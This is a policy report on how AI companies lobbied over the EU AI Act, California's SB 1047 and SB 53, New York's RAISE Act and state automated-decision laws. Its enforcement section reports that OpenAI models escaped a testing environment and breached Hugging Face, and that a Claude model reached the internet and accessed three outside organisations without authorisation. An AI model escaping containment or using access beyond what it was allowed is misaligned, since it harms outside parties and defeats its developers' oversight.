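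Signing the Code is weak evidence that a company liked the rules. Signing brought more legal certainty, and Caroli and Uuk expected the AI Office to give signatories time to put the Code into practice, while a company that stayed out would lose some of the regulator's trust. Mistral's public positions were a poor guide to what it did next. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in spring 2025 that regulation was not Europe's problem. He then signed the July letter asking for a two-year pause, and four weeks later Mistral was among the first companies to sign the Code. OpenAI soon proposed that California accept compliance with the Code in place of compliance with the state's own rules.

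### Enforcement against OpenAI and Anthropic

For the first year the Commission could not fine model developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate them and fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales.

On 31 July, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI, preparing for the date, had publicly set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. Earlier in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

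Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said on 9 October that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation, and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds, citing the same report, that both had already provided documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged these insufficient.

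On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's questions.

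Some lawyers think the Act does not cover these breaches, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act's strictest duties would not apply at some of the most dangerous moments, when a laboratory has built a model but not yet released it. During the 2023 negotiations, Microsoft asked lawmakers to exempt models that were not on the market. A broad reading of the research exemption would give developers much of the same protection.

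Public information so far suggests that the two laboratories have cooperated, at least by sending documents before anyone could compel them to. Their response to a fine would be a much better test of whether they accept the rules.

### The case for delaying the high-risk rules

Fisher Phillips' *European Industry Pushes Back on the EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's briefing, names Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Siemens Energy and Mistral among the companies behind the letter of 3 July. Most of these six make or use products that contain AI and do not sell general-purpose models. The signatories called the rules "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" and said they could not comply while standards and guidelines were unfinished. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports that the Commission declined a general grace period. However,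 Virkkunen left open the possibility of targeted delays if the standards were not ready in time.

The companies were right about the standards. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but it does not say how accurate a CV-ranking tool must be or how to test it. Standards are supposed to answer such questions, and without them the vendor has to choose its own tests and hope that the regulator agrees. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, for the standards in May 2023. According to Marcelin, they missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, two months after the high-risk rules were originally due to begin, and the rest are still in development.

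Caroli and Uuk wrote that "the compliance tools are ready", but that was true only of the rules for AI models. The 46 chief executives asked for a delay to both sets of duties in one request, although the case for delay was weak for the model rules and strong for the other set.

The complaint about overlap is harder to judge. A company that makes a robot with an AI safety component must meet both EU machinery law and the AI Act, and may have to prove its compliance twice. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that eventually granted the delay, lawmakers said that the AI Act adds to product law without duplicating it, because it addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack. They also noted that companies can build the AI assessment into their existing risk and quality systems. But later in the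 preamble they accepted that overlaps might arise for machinery, and they changed the rules for that sector.

### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. The part on AI would have postponed the high-risk rules until standards and other support were ready, but no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, called this a "deregulate to accelerate" strategy and warned that a biased model could cause someone to lose out on a loan without their knowledge (Euronews, 2025).

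Parliament, which had wanted stricter rules than the Council in 2023, now wanted looser ones. Parliament proposed taking AI in already regulated products, including medical devices, toys, connected cars and machinery, almost entirely out of the Act, according to the law firm Matheson's *EU Legislators Reach Agreement on AI Digital Omnibus Regulation*. The Council resisted, repeating campaigners' concern that product law does not deal properly with the risks of AI. The talks collapsed over this on 28 April 2026. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after about nine hours, according to the British trade association techUK's *EU AI Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). The new law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started.

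The final law replaced the Commission's flexible delay with fixed dates, which A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists among the main compromises. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

| Request | Who made it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-year pause on the model rules | 46 chief executives, July 2025 | Refused |
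| Two-year pause on the high-risk rules | The same 46 | 16 months for listed uses, 12 months for AI in regulated products |
| Take machinery out of the Act's high-risk rules | DigitalEurope and over 50 associations | Granted, but machinery law must adopt matching requirements by August 2028 |
| End the overlap for medical devices | DigitalEurope | Refused for now, though the Commission may remove duplicate requirements later |
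| No registration for systems that a company judges not to be high-risk | CCIA Europe, supporting the Commission's proposal | Refused, but with a simpler form |
| 12 more months to label AI-generated content | CCIA Europe | Four months, only for systems already on the market |

Parliament and the Council also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient is less likely to count as high-risk. They softened the duty to train staff in AI and gave smaller companies more relief. But they also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

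The AI Office also gained exclusive authority, with some exceptions, over AI systems built by the same corporate group as their underlying model. A laboratory that sells a chatbot built on its own model therefore answers mostly to one regulator in Brussels instead of national authorities in 27 countries. Some companies may prefer that, although the same office is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic.

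Business welcomed the later dates but little else. CCIA Europe's *AI Omnibus* (2026) called the postponement "the bare minimum". The law firm Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that both BSA and CCIA Europe said the package did little else to reduce the burden, apart from the change for machinery. DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus* (2026) was more positive. It said a typical small manufacturer would save up to €600,000 in duplicate first-year costs, a figure based on work by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which both have an interest in the issue. The TÜV Association, which represents German inspection companies and so also has an interest, criticised the machinery change for fragmenting the rules.

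Some outside critics agreed that the Act's content had barely changed. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). White & Case advised businesses in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that they had more time but not materially less work.

For some products, though, the delay does reduce the work companies must do. The new rules generally exempt types of high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules took effect, unless their design changes significantly. Each month of delay therefore lets companies bring to market more hiring and credit-scoring tools that can stay exempt for years. Software changes often, so many of these products will eventually lose the exemption, but consumer advocates still had good reason to fear weaker protection, as Table.Media's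 *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026) reported they did.

### Which rules did companies resist more?

Since August 2025, companies have pushed harder in public against the high-risk rules. Industry fought over the rules' dates, scope and overlap with product law for most of a year, and more than 50 associations signed DigitalEurope's letter on industrial AI. In November 2023, nearly all organised industry had defended the risk tiers against new duties on models. Companies seem to resist whichever duties are about to start, which would explain the apparent reversal. In 2023 the new threat was model rules, and by 2026 it was a deadline for high-risk uses. In July 2025, when both were approaching, the 46 chief executives objected to both.

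Lobbying on the model rules was also harder to see, because developers could press for changes to the Code in workshops closed to everyone else and had less need of open letters. They may have gained more from those workshops than the chief executives gained from their letter, though outsiders cannot measure how much.

European companies that use AI wanted different things from American technology companies, mostly because their products differed. DigitalEurope concentrated on machinery, medical devices and radio equipment. CCIA Europe, whose members include several of the largest American technology companies, complained about the requirements to label AI-generated content and register AI systems. Each asked for relief from the duties most relevant to its members' businesses.

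One reason an airline or a carmaker would want to pause rules for model developers is that it can become one by accident. Fisher Phillips warned employers that modifying a general-purpose model, for instance by training it further on their own data, could make them "providers" with the full set of duties, and advised them to leave such work to outside suppliers if they could.

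## Why did companies fight California's SB 1047 and mostly accept SB 53?

While European companies argued over the AI Act, California's legislature passed two bills that covered only developers of the most powerful AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Since both bills were narrow, breadth can't explain why most of the industry fought the first and tolerated the second.

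### What the two bills required

Most of the terms below come from an analysis of SB 53 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) published days before the final vote. The audit date comes from the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, and the deadline for incident reports comes from *Guide to SB 1047* by the blogger thezvi.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law, 2025) |
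| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training compute | Over 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow one, take reasonable care, and release no model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish and follow one, with no standard for what it must achieve |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No duty |
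| Audits | Yearly outside audit from 2026 | None, but the plan must describe any use of outside assessors |
| Liability and penalties | Fines of up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, plus damages and court orders | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, with no new liability for harm |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
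| Whistleblowers | Employees could report violations to the Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Covers only employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
| Cloud companies | Must check whether customers plan to train a covered model | No duty |

The fine for a first violation of SB 1047 could have reached $50 million for a training run that cost $500 million. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a safety plan.

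SB 1047 would also have let a court decide whether a developer had been careful enough. Under SB 53 a court can decide only whether the developer published the required documents, told the truth in them and did what its own plan said.

### The case against SB 1047

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the state Senate passed it 32–1 in May. Most of the letters against it came that summer, while the bill was in the Assembly.

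The most common objection was to liability for what other people do with a model. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other associations, including CCIA, TechNet and the National Venture Capital Association, compared a developer to an engine designer. They said it would be absurd to hold the designer responsible for every dangerous car someone later built around the engine.

Anthropic (2024) had already answered this argument well in a July letter to the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. The company agreed that courts should not blame a laptop maker when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the maker cannot prevent this. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help with an attack, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to look into catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

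This answer is weaker for companies that let people download their models, because anyone can train the refusals out of a downloaded model. The engine comparison therefore fits Meta much better than Anthropic, and Meta was among the bill's most vocal opponents.

In June 2024, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener to complain of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and said the bill required safety testing for which no benchmarks existed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta also argued that fear of liability would discourage developers from releasing open models, which start-ups use because they are cheap.

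The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* similarly pointed out that a developer cannot carry out the shutdown duty on copies that other people have downloaded. Wiener fixed this defect. By mid-2024, the text that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed applied the duty only to copies "controlled by a developer". The Chamber of Commerce was still objecting to "kill switches" in September.

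Other objections exaggerated what the bill required. The Chamber of Commerce said developers would have to guarantee that nobody would misuse their models, but the mid-2024 text required "reasonable assurance," which it defined as less than certainty, and the final bill required reasonable care. The associations raised a better point in asking whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not rule out a catastrophe caused by someone else. The bill left that question to the courts, so a company's lawyers could not have known the answer in advance.

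### Would it have hurt start-ups?

More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter, circulated by Y Combinator, saying that vague language in SB 1047 could "kill California tech". They also warned that developers might go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill in California* (2024). The warning about jail came from a clause requiring developers to certify their safety tests under penalty of perjury, so the crime would have been lying about the tests.

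Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the start-up argument in the most detail, in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. The firm said the $100 million threshold was largely meaningless because many AI start-ups had raised more than that. But the threshold counted only the cost of computing power for a single model, and a company that raises $100 million also has to pay for other costs such as staff, data and failed experiments.

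The firm also said that at least three existing models, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1, already exceeded a lower threshold in the bill, 3 × 10^25 operations. It had misread the bill. The lower threshold applied to companies that fine-tuned (trained further) a model already over the main threshold, and these three were original models.

Andreessen Horowitz compared the threshold to the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" slower than a modern phone. The comparison fits the count of computing operations, but SB 1047 also had a $100 million cost test. As computing became cheaper, a training run of 10^26 operations would eventually have cost too little for the bill to cover.

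The perjury complaint was more reasonable. Executives would have had to swear to the size of risks that nobody knows how to measure, and as Andreessen Horowitz pointed out, lawyers would probably have responded by writing long lists of every imaginable danger. Large companies can also afford those lawyers more easily than small ones.

Supporters of SB 1047 correctly said that very few start-ups would have had any duties under the bill. Opponents had a better argument, which was that start-ups would suffer if the bill led Meta to stop publishing its models. Nobody could test that in advance, and only Meta knew how likely it was to stop.

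### Objections to any state law

OpenAI objected to a state doing the regulating. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) said that biological, chemical and nuclear risks were matters of national security and that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them. It thought states should work on issues such as bias in hiring, deepfakes, and building data centres and power plants. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI's only complaint about the safety plans was that state officials would enforce them.

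OpenAI was in effect proposing that states regulate high-risk uses of AI, with rules that would mostly affect its customers, and that only Congress regulate its models. Congress had passed no such rules for models, although OpenAI's chief executive had asked senators for a licensing system in May 2023.

SIIA and CTA (2024), trade associations for software and consumer electronics, also wanted to leave frontier safety to the federal government, in their case to its new AI Safety Institute. NetChoice (2024), which represents internet companies, denied that there was a problem to solve and called the harms "theoretical." It correctly pointed out that nobody had yet caused mass casualties by misusing a foundation model, but the bill was meant to prevent the first such event.

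Google and Microsoft both wrote to lawmakers about SB 1047, and Google said the bill would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The Markup noticed that Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about the bill's whistleblower protections, which are hard to oppose in public.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic was the only large laboratory that tried to rewrite SB 1047 instead of stopping it. In a July letter, it took the position "support if amended". It wanted each developer to publish a safety plan but did not want the state to decide the plan's contents, because nobody yet knew what worked. Anthropic had spent months writing its own plan and had found many ambiguities when it first applied the plan to a product.

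Anthropic proposed liability in place of rules. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its weak safety plan had contributed, even if someone else had carried out the attack. The Chamber of Commerce wanted the opposite, since the associations mainly objected to liability for other people's acts.

Wiener accepted many of the changes in August. According to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*, he believed he had addressed the "core concerns" of Anthropic and many others in the industry. The table below shows what happened to the main requests in August and later in SB 53.

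| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new Frontier Model Division | Division abolished, but another state agency took over some of its powers | No such regulator |
| Before any harm occurs, penalise little more than missing or dishonest plans | Largely adopted, though the Attorney General could still seek court orders | Adopted |
| Judge a developer's liability for a catastrophe partly by the quality of its plan | Adopted | No liability rule |
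| No customer checks by cloud companies | Not adopted | Adopted |
| 15 days to report incidents | Not adopted | Adopted |
| No whistleblower rules for contractors | Not adopted | Adopted |

On 21 August, the day OpenAI declared its opposition, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had asked for. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but that the company was not certain. This was much weaker than an endorsement, and a year later Amodei described the company's view to KQED as "mixed feelings".

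The two laboratories had similar business models and safety frameworks, so complying with the bill would have cost them about the same. They disagreed mainly about whether to wait for Congress. Anthropic agreed that federal rules would be better in theory but doubted that Congress would act in time, and it thought serious misuse could become possible within one to three years.

Elon Musk supported the bill more clearly, writing on X on 26 August that it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass it. He said he had argued for AI regulation for more than 20 years because governments regulate any other product that could endanger the public. His own laboratory, xAI, was planning training runs large enough to fall under the same rules, which weakens the sceptical reading that he supported the bill to burden OpenAI, a rival he was suing.

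### Newsom's veto

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or worked in a high-risk setting.

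The Chamber of Commerce had made the first argument to him three weeks earlier. The second resembles the argument Google and Microsoft made in Brussels in 2022, that governments should regulate uses.

Newsom was right that small models were quickly becoming capable, as OpenAI's o1-mini had just shown. But if small models are also dangerous, it makes more sense to cover them too than to leave the large ones alone. SB 1047 would have allowed the state to change its thresholds by regulation. Dangerous abilities also usually appear first in the largest models, since much of the progress in AI has come from using more computing power for training.

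Regulating AI systems by use doesn't work well for preventing catastrophes either. Employers will obey rules about hiring tools, but someone who wants a chatbot's help with a pathogen won't obey rules about high-risk uses, so the developer is the last party in the chain that a law can usefully address.

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 is also hard to reconcile with his message vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 does not consider whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, and it has the same compute threshold as SB 1047. Only his complaint about "stringent standards" is consistent with both decisions, because SB 53 has almost none.

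### An expert report and a shorter bill

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group to recommend how to regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so it was hard for the industry to dismiss the group as acting for the bill's supporters.

The group's final report, published on 17 June 2025, recommended public information about safety practices, a system for reporting incidents, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation. It also found that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the March draft, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

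Wiener wrote those recommendations into SB 53 and then cut the bill back in early September, days before the deadline to pass it. The committee's analysis lists the cuts:

- The amended bill dropped outside audits, although the working group had emphasised independent evaluation.
- The revenue threshold for the fullest duties rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
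- The Attorney General lost the power to change which developers the law covers. The state's technology department can only recommend changes to the Legislature.
- Developers no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally. They send summaries to the state in confidence.
- Several kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm.

The last of these may matter most, because a loss of control over a model now counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. On a plain reading, OpenAI would have had to report its models' 2026 breach of Hugging Face to California only if somebody was hurt or the models had also deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The earlier version of the bill would probably have given the state more warning of such events.

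It isn't certain who asked for each cut. A Politico story that KQED links to described the amendments as having "apparent input from OpenAI" and others.

### Who accepted SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, becoming the first large AI company to do so. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's SB 1047 (Anthropic, 2025). It said the law would formalise practices that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed, and would stop competitors from quietly cutting back on them. The company still wanted the law to require more detail about tests and to let regulators update the rules.

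But SB 53 lacked a kind of incentive that Anthropic had called essential in 2024. Amodei told Newsom that year that transparency alone might let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He wanted a stronger incentive, such as liability for catastrophes, and SB 53 has none for a developer whose plan is weak. Anthropic didn't mention liability in its 2025 list of improvements. It may have decided that a light law was better than a second veto, which would be a reasonable view, but it didn't give that reason in its endorsement.

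OpenAI neither supported nor publicly opposed SB 53. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom asking for harmonised rules, under which California would treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SB 53 partly matched this proposal. The state's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state's, but only if the federal rule is at least as strict. The bill gave no such status to the European code.

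A year earlier OpenAI had argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models. That objection applied equally to SB 53, so either OpenAI had changed its mind or it had never cared about the principle as much as the content of the bill. The US Senate had also voted down an attempt to block state AI laws in July 2025, so companies may have preferred a mild law in California to whatever other states would write.

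Meta also stayed out of the public fight, though it planned two political action committees to back AI-friendly candidates, one of them for California, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Its silence contrasts with its refusal that same summer to sign any of the EU's Code. SB 53 would have burdened Meta less than the Code, which had a chapter on copyright. SB 53 also had no liability for harm done with downloaded models, which had been Meta's main worry about SB 1047.

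### The associations kept objecting

The Assembly analysis of 11 September lists more than 50 supporters of SB 53, mostly campaign groups, unions and safety organisations. Anthropic is the only frontier developer among them. None of Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI is listed as a supporter or opponent.

Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, BSA, the Consumer Technology Association and a Los Angeles business federation opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet and the Insights Association, which represents market researchers, took an "oppose unless amended" position. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments.

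In a joint letter, the Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet thanked Wiener for the improvements and asked for a 60-day period to fix violations before any fine, flexible deadlines for incident reports and stronger protection for trade secrets. They also wanted the bill to make clear that a developer has no duties for a model that an unrelated company has substantially modified. That last request was what remained of the 2024 argument about engines. It is fair, since SB 53 says little about who is responsible after such a change.

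More surprisingly, their first request was that the bill "focus on model risk, not developer size" and stop treating companies with under $500 million in revenue more leniently. In the letter, they cited DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory, as proof that small companies can build powerful models, and quoted the working group's caution against thresholds based on company size.

In 2024, the same three associations told Newsom that SB 1047 would devastate start-ups. A year later, they asked him to put more duties on smaller developers. Both times they called model size a poor measure of risk, but their position on small companies changed. Their point about DeepSeek is right, but removing the revenue threshold would also have brought new opponents to the bill. Amodei told KQED that he liked the distinction it drew partly because Anthropic did not want to be "accused of stifling competition".

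The Chamber of Commerce also wrote in its 2024 letter that its members might support "something similar" the next year if it built on federal standards. SB 53 came close to what the Chamber had described, and the governor's experts backed it, but the associations still did not support it.

SB 53 requires a company with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a frontier model to publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, report critical incidents and follow the whistleblower rules. Chamber of Progress's claim that the law imposed "sweeping restrictions" that would chill entrepreneurship is therefore hard to take seriously.

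### Why the laboratories gave way

The best explanation is that SB 53 imposes lighter duties. It contains none of the provisions that companies attacked hardest in 2024: liability for downstream harm, the shutdown capability, the customer checks and the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk. It mostly requires paperwork that the large laboratories already produced. Wiener's office described the bill as turning voluntary commitments into law.

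Complying with SB 53 also took less new work because most of the large laboratories had already signed the EU's Code of Practice. SB 53 required less detailed documents than the code, but companies had to publish them, whereas the EU receives its documents privately.

The working group probably also helped, since it gave Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, a reason to sign SB 53. But its report cannot be the main reason companies accepted the law, because the final text left out independent evaluation, the recommendation they would have liked least.

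### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act provides a second test of whether companies' positions depended on how burdensome a bill was, because its burden fell between those of the two California bills. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required large developers to write a safety plan and report critical incidents. But it gave them 72 hours to report, protected contractors as well as employees, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

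The industry fought New York's RAISE Act. In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it would campaign against the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments brought it much closer to SB 53, including the same $500 million revenue threshold, and set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and added an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, which California does not have. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result and repeated that they would prefer a federal law. The Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

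In both California and New York, large laboratories accepted a frontier-only law once legislators had cut the penalties and let developers decide what their safety plans would contain. They accepted New York's law even though it set a shorter reporting deadline and created a new office, which suggests that they cared more about fines and liability than about reporting to a regulator.

### Since SB 53 took effect

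SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. When Anthropic published its compliance framework for the law shortly beforehand, it again asked for a federal transparency standard.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that its published framework promised for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act on their own over long periods, which it said this one could not. The dispute under SB 53 is about what OpenAI's own framework means, whereas SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

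## How did companies respond to broad state laws on automated decisions?

In August 2024, OpenAI told Scott Wiener that states should leave frontier models to the federal government and work on problems such as bias in hiring. Some states were already doing that. Colorado had enacted a broad law on automated decisions in May, and legislators in California, Virginia and Connecticut wrote similar bills. By December 2026, none of the four states had such a law in its original form.

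### What the bills required

The bills cover "consequential decisions", such as who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. If software makes such a decision or helps a human make one, both its developer and the organisation using it have duties.

California's AB 1018 is the most detailed example. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 text, describes what the bill would have required. Before selling a CV-ranking tool, a vendor would have had to measure its accuracy for each approved use and assess whether it was likely to have a "disparate impact", meaning a worse effect on one group, such as women, even if nobody intended it. An outside auditor would have checked that the vendor had complied. The vendor would have repeated the evaluation at least once a year and given employers the results.

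An employer using the tool would have had to tell each applicant beforehand which personal characteristics the tool used and whether a human would review its output. In most cases applicants could have opted out. The employer would have had to explain its decision within five days, and applicants could have corrected wrong data and appealed. An employer that used the tool on more than 6,000 people in three years would also have needed an independent impact assessment, a study of how the tool performed in practice and whom it disadvantaged.

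The committee gave Amazon's recruiting engine as an example of the problem. Amazon trained the engine on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and by 2015 it realised that the engine was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. Amazon's own specialists found the fault, and the bill would have made such checks compulsory.

### Colorado's law never took effect

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's SB 24-205 in May 2024 despite misgivings, and asked legislators to improve it. The law required companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk systems. It also required deployers to run risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments.

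Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reports that critics immediately objected to the broad scope of Colorado's law, the burden on businesses adopting AI in the state and uncertainty about how to comply. The legislature moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI then challenged the law in court. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that after a federal lawsuit the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the original law that summer. Musk had supported SB 1047 and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, so the company was opposing a broad law after accepting rules limited to frontier models.

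On 14 May 2026, Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189. It removed the risk programmes and annual assessments, which Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* ranks among the old law's most burdensome requirements. It also dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. The new law mostly keeps the notices, explanations and human review described earlier, and it makes special accommodations for hospitals, insurers, lenders and universities.

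Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to wider worries about overregulation, citing the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its high-risk rules. The EU's delay can't have had much influence, because Colorado's work group had produced a draft in March and negotiators in Brussels didn't agree on the delay until 7 May.

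The dispute isn't quite over. Besides the xAI case, Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 that clarify what companies have to disclose, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

### Virginia's veto

Virginia's HB 2094 narrowly passed both chambers in February 2025. Developers would have had to disclose the risks and limits of AI used in consequential decisions and try to prevent discrimination. Deployers would have needed a risk-management plan, but according to IAPP's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*, they could instead have followed one of several frameworks with industry support. That option should have made compliance cheaper for companies already using one of those frameworks.

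The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked Governor Glenn Youngkin on 19 February to veto the Virginia bill. It argued that a state should rely on existing law and add risk-based rules only where that law failed. It also complained that nobody had properly analysed how the liability and impact-assessment provisions would affect smaller businesses, or whether those provisions conflicted with current Virginia law.

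Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March, calling it "a burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework", according to Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill*. Michelle Maldonado, the Democratic delegate who sponsored it, replied that it would have kept AI from being used to discriminate in housing, health care and education. Pluribus News reported that venture capital and free-market groups had attacked the prospect of differing state laws in the preceding months, and that earlier in March a Texas Republican had abandoned a bill that borrowed from Colorado's.

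### California's general bill and its workplace bill

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, proposed a law on automated decisions three years in a row. Her second attempt, AB 2930, passed the Assembly in 2024. The Senate then narrowed it to employment decisions, and it lapsed at the end of the session.

AB 1018 followed in 2025, sponsored by the service workers' union SEIU California and the campaign group TechEquity Action. The privacy group EPIC joined a coalition of 48 organisations supporting the bill, according to its *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems* (2025). The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that objected to the bill's breadth, workability and cost, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1018*. The Consumer Technology Association and the American Staffing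 Association also opposed it.

The Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50 votes to 16 in June 2025, but Bauer-Kahan paused it on 12 September, in the last hours of the session. LAist reported that she wanted more time to talk to Governor Newsom and more than 70 opponents. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) gives the industry much of the responsibility for the delay. The bill also had opponents outside the technology industry. The Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, took an "oppose unless amended" position, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that hospitals opposed the bill through a coalition.

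Bauer-Kahan brought back a much reduced version of the bill in August 2026. The comparison below uses the July 2025 analysis and the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1018*.

| | July 2025 | 28 August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions covered | 16 kinds, including arbitration, elections and internet access | Seven kinds |
| Vendor's main duty | Evaluate accuracy and bias every year, with an outside auditor | Give deployers instructions and technical information |
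| Opting out | Allowed in most cases | Dropped |
| Explanation afterwards | Within five days, for any outcome | Within 30 days, only for adverse outcomes |
| Independent assessment | Every three years, for deployers above 6,000 people | Dropped |
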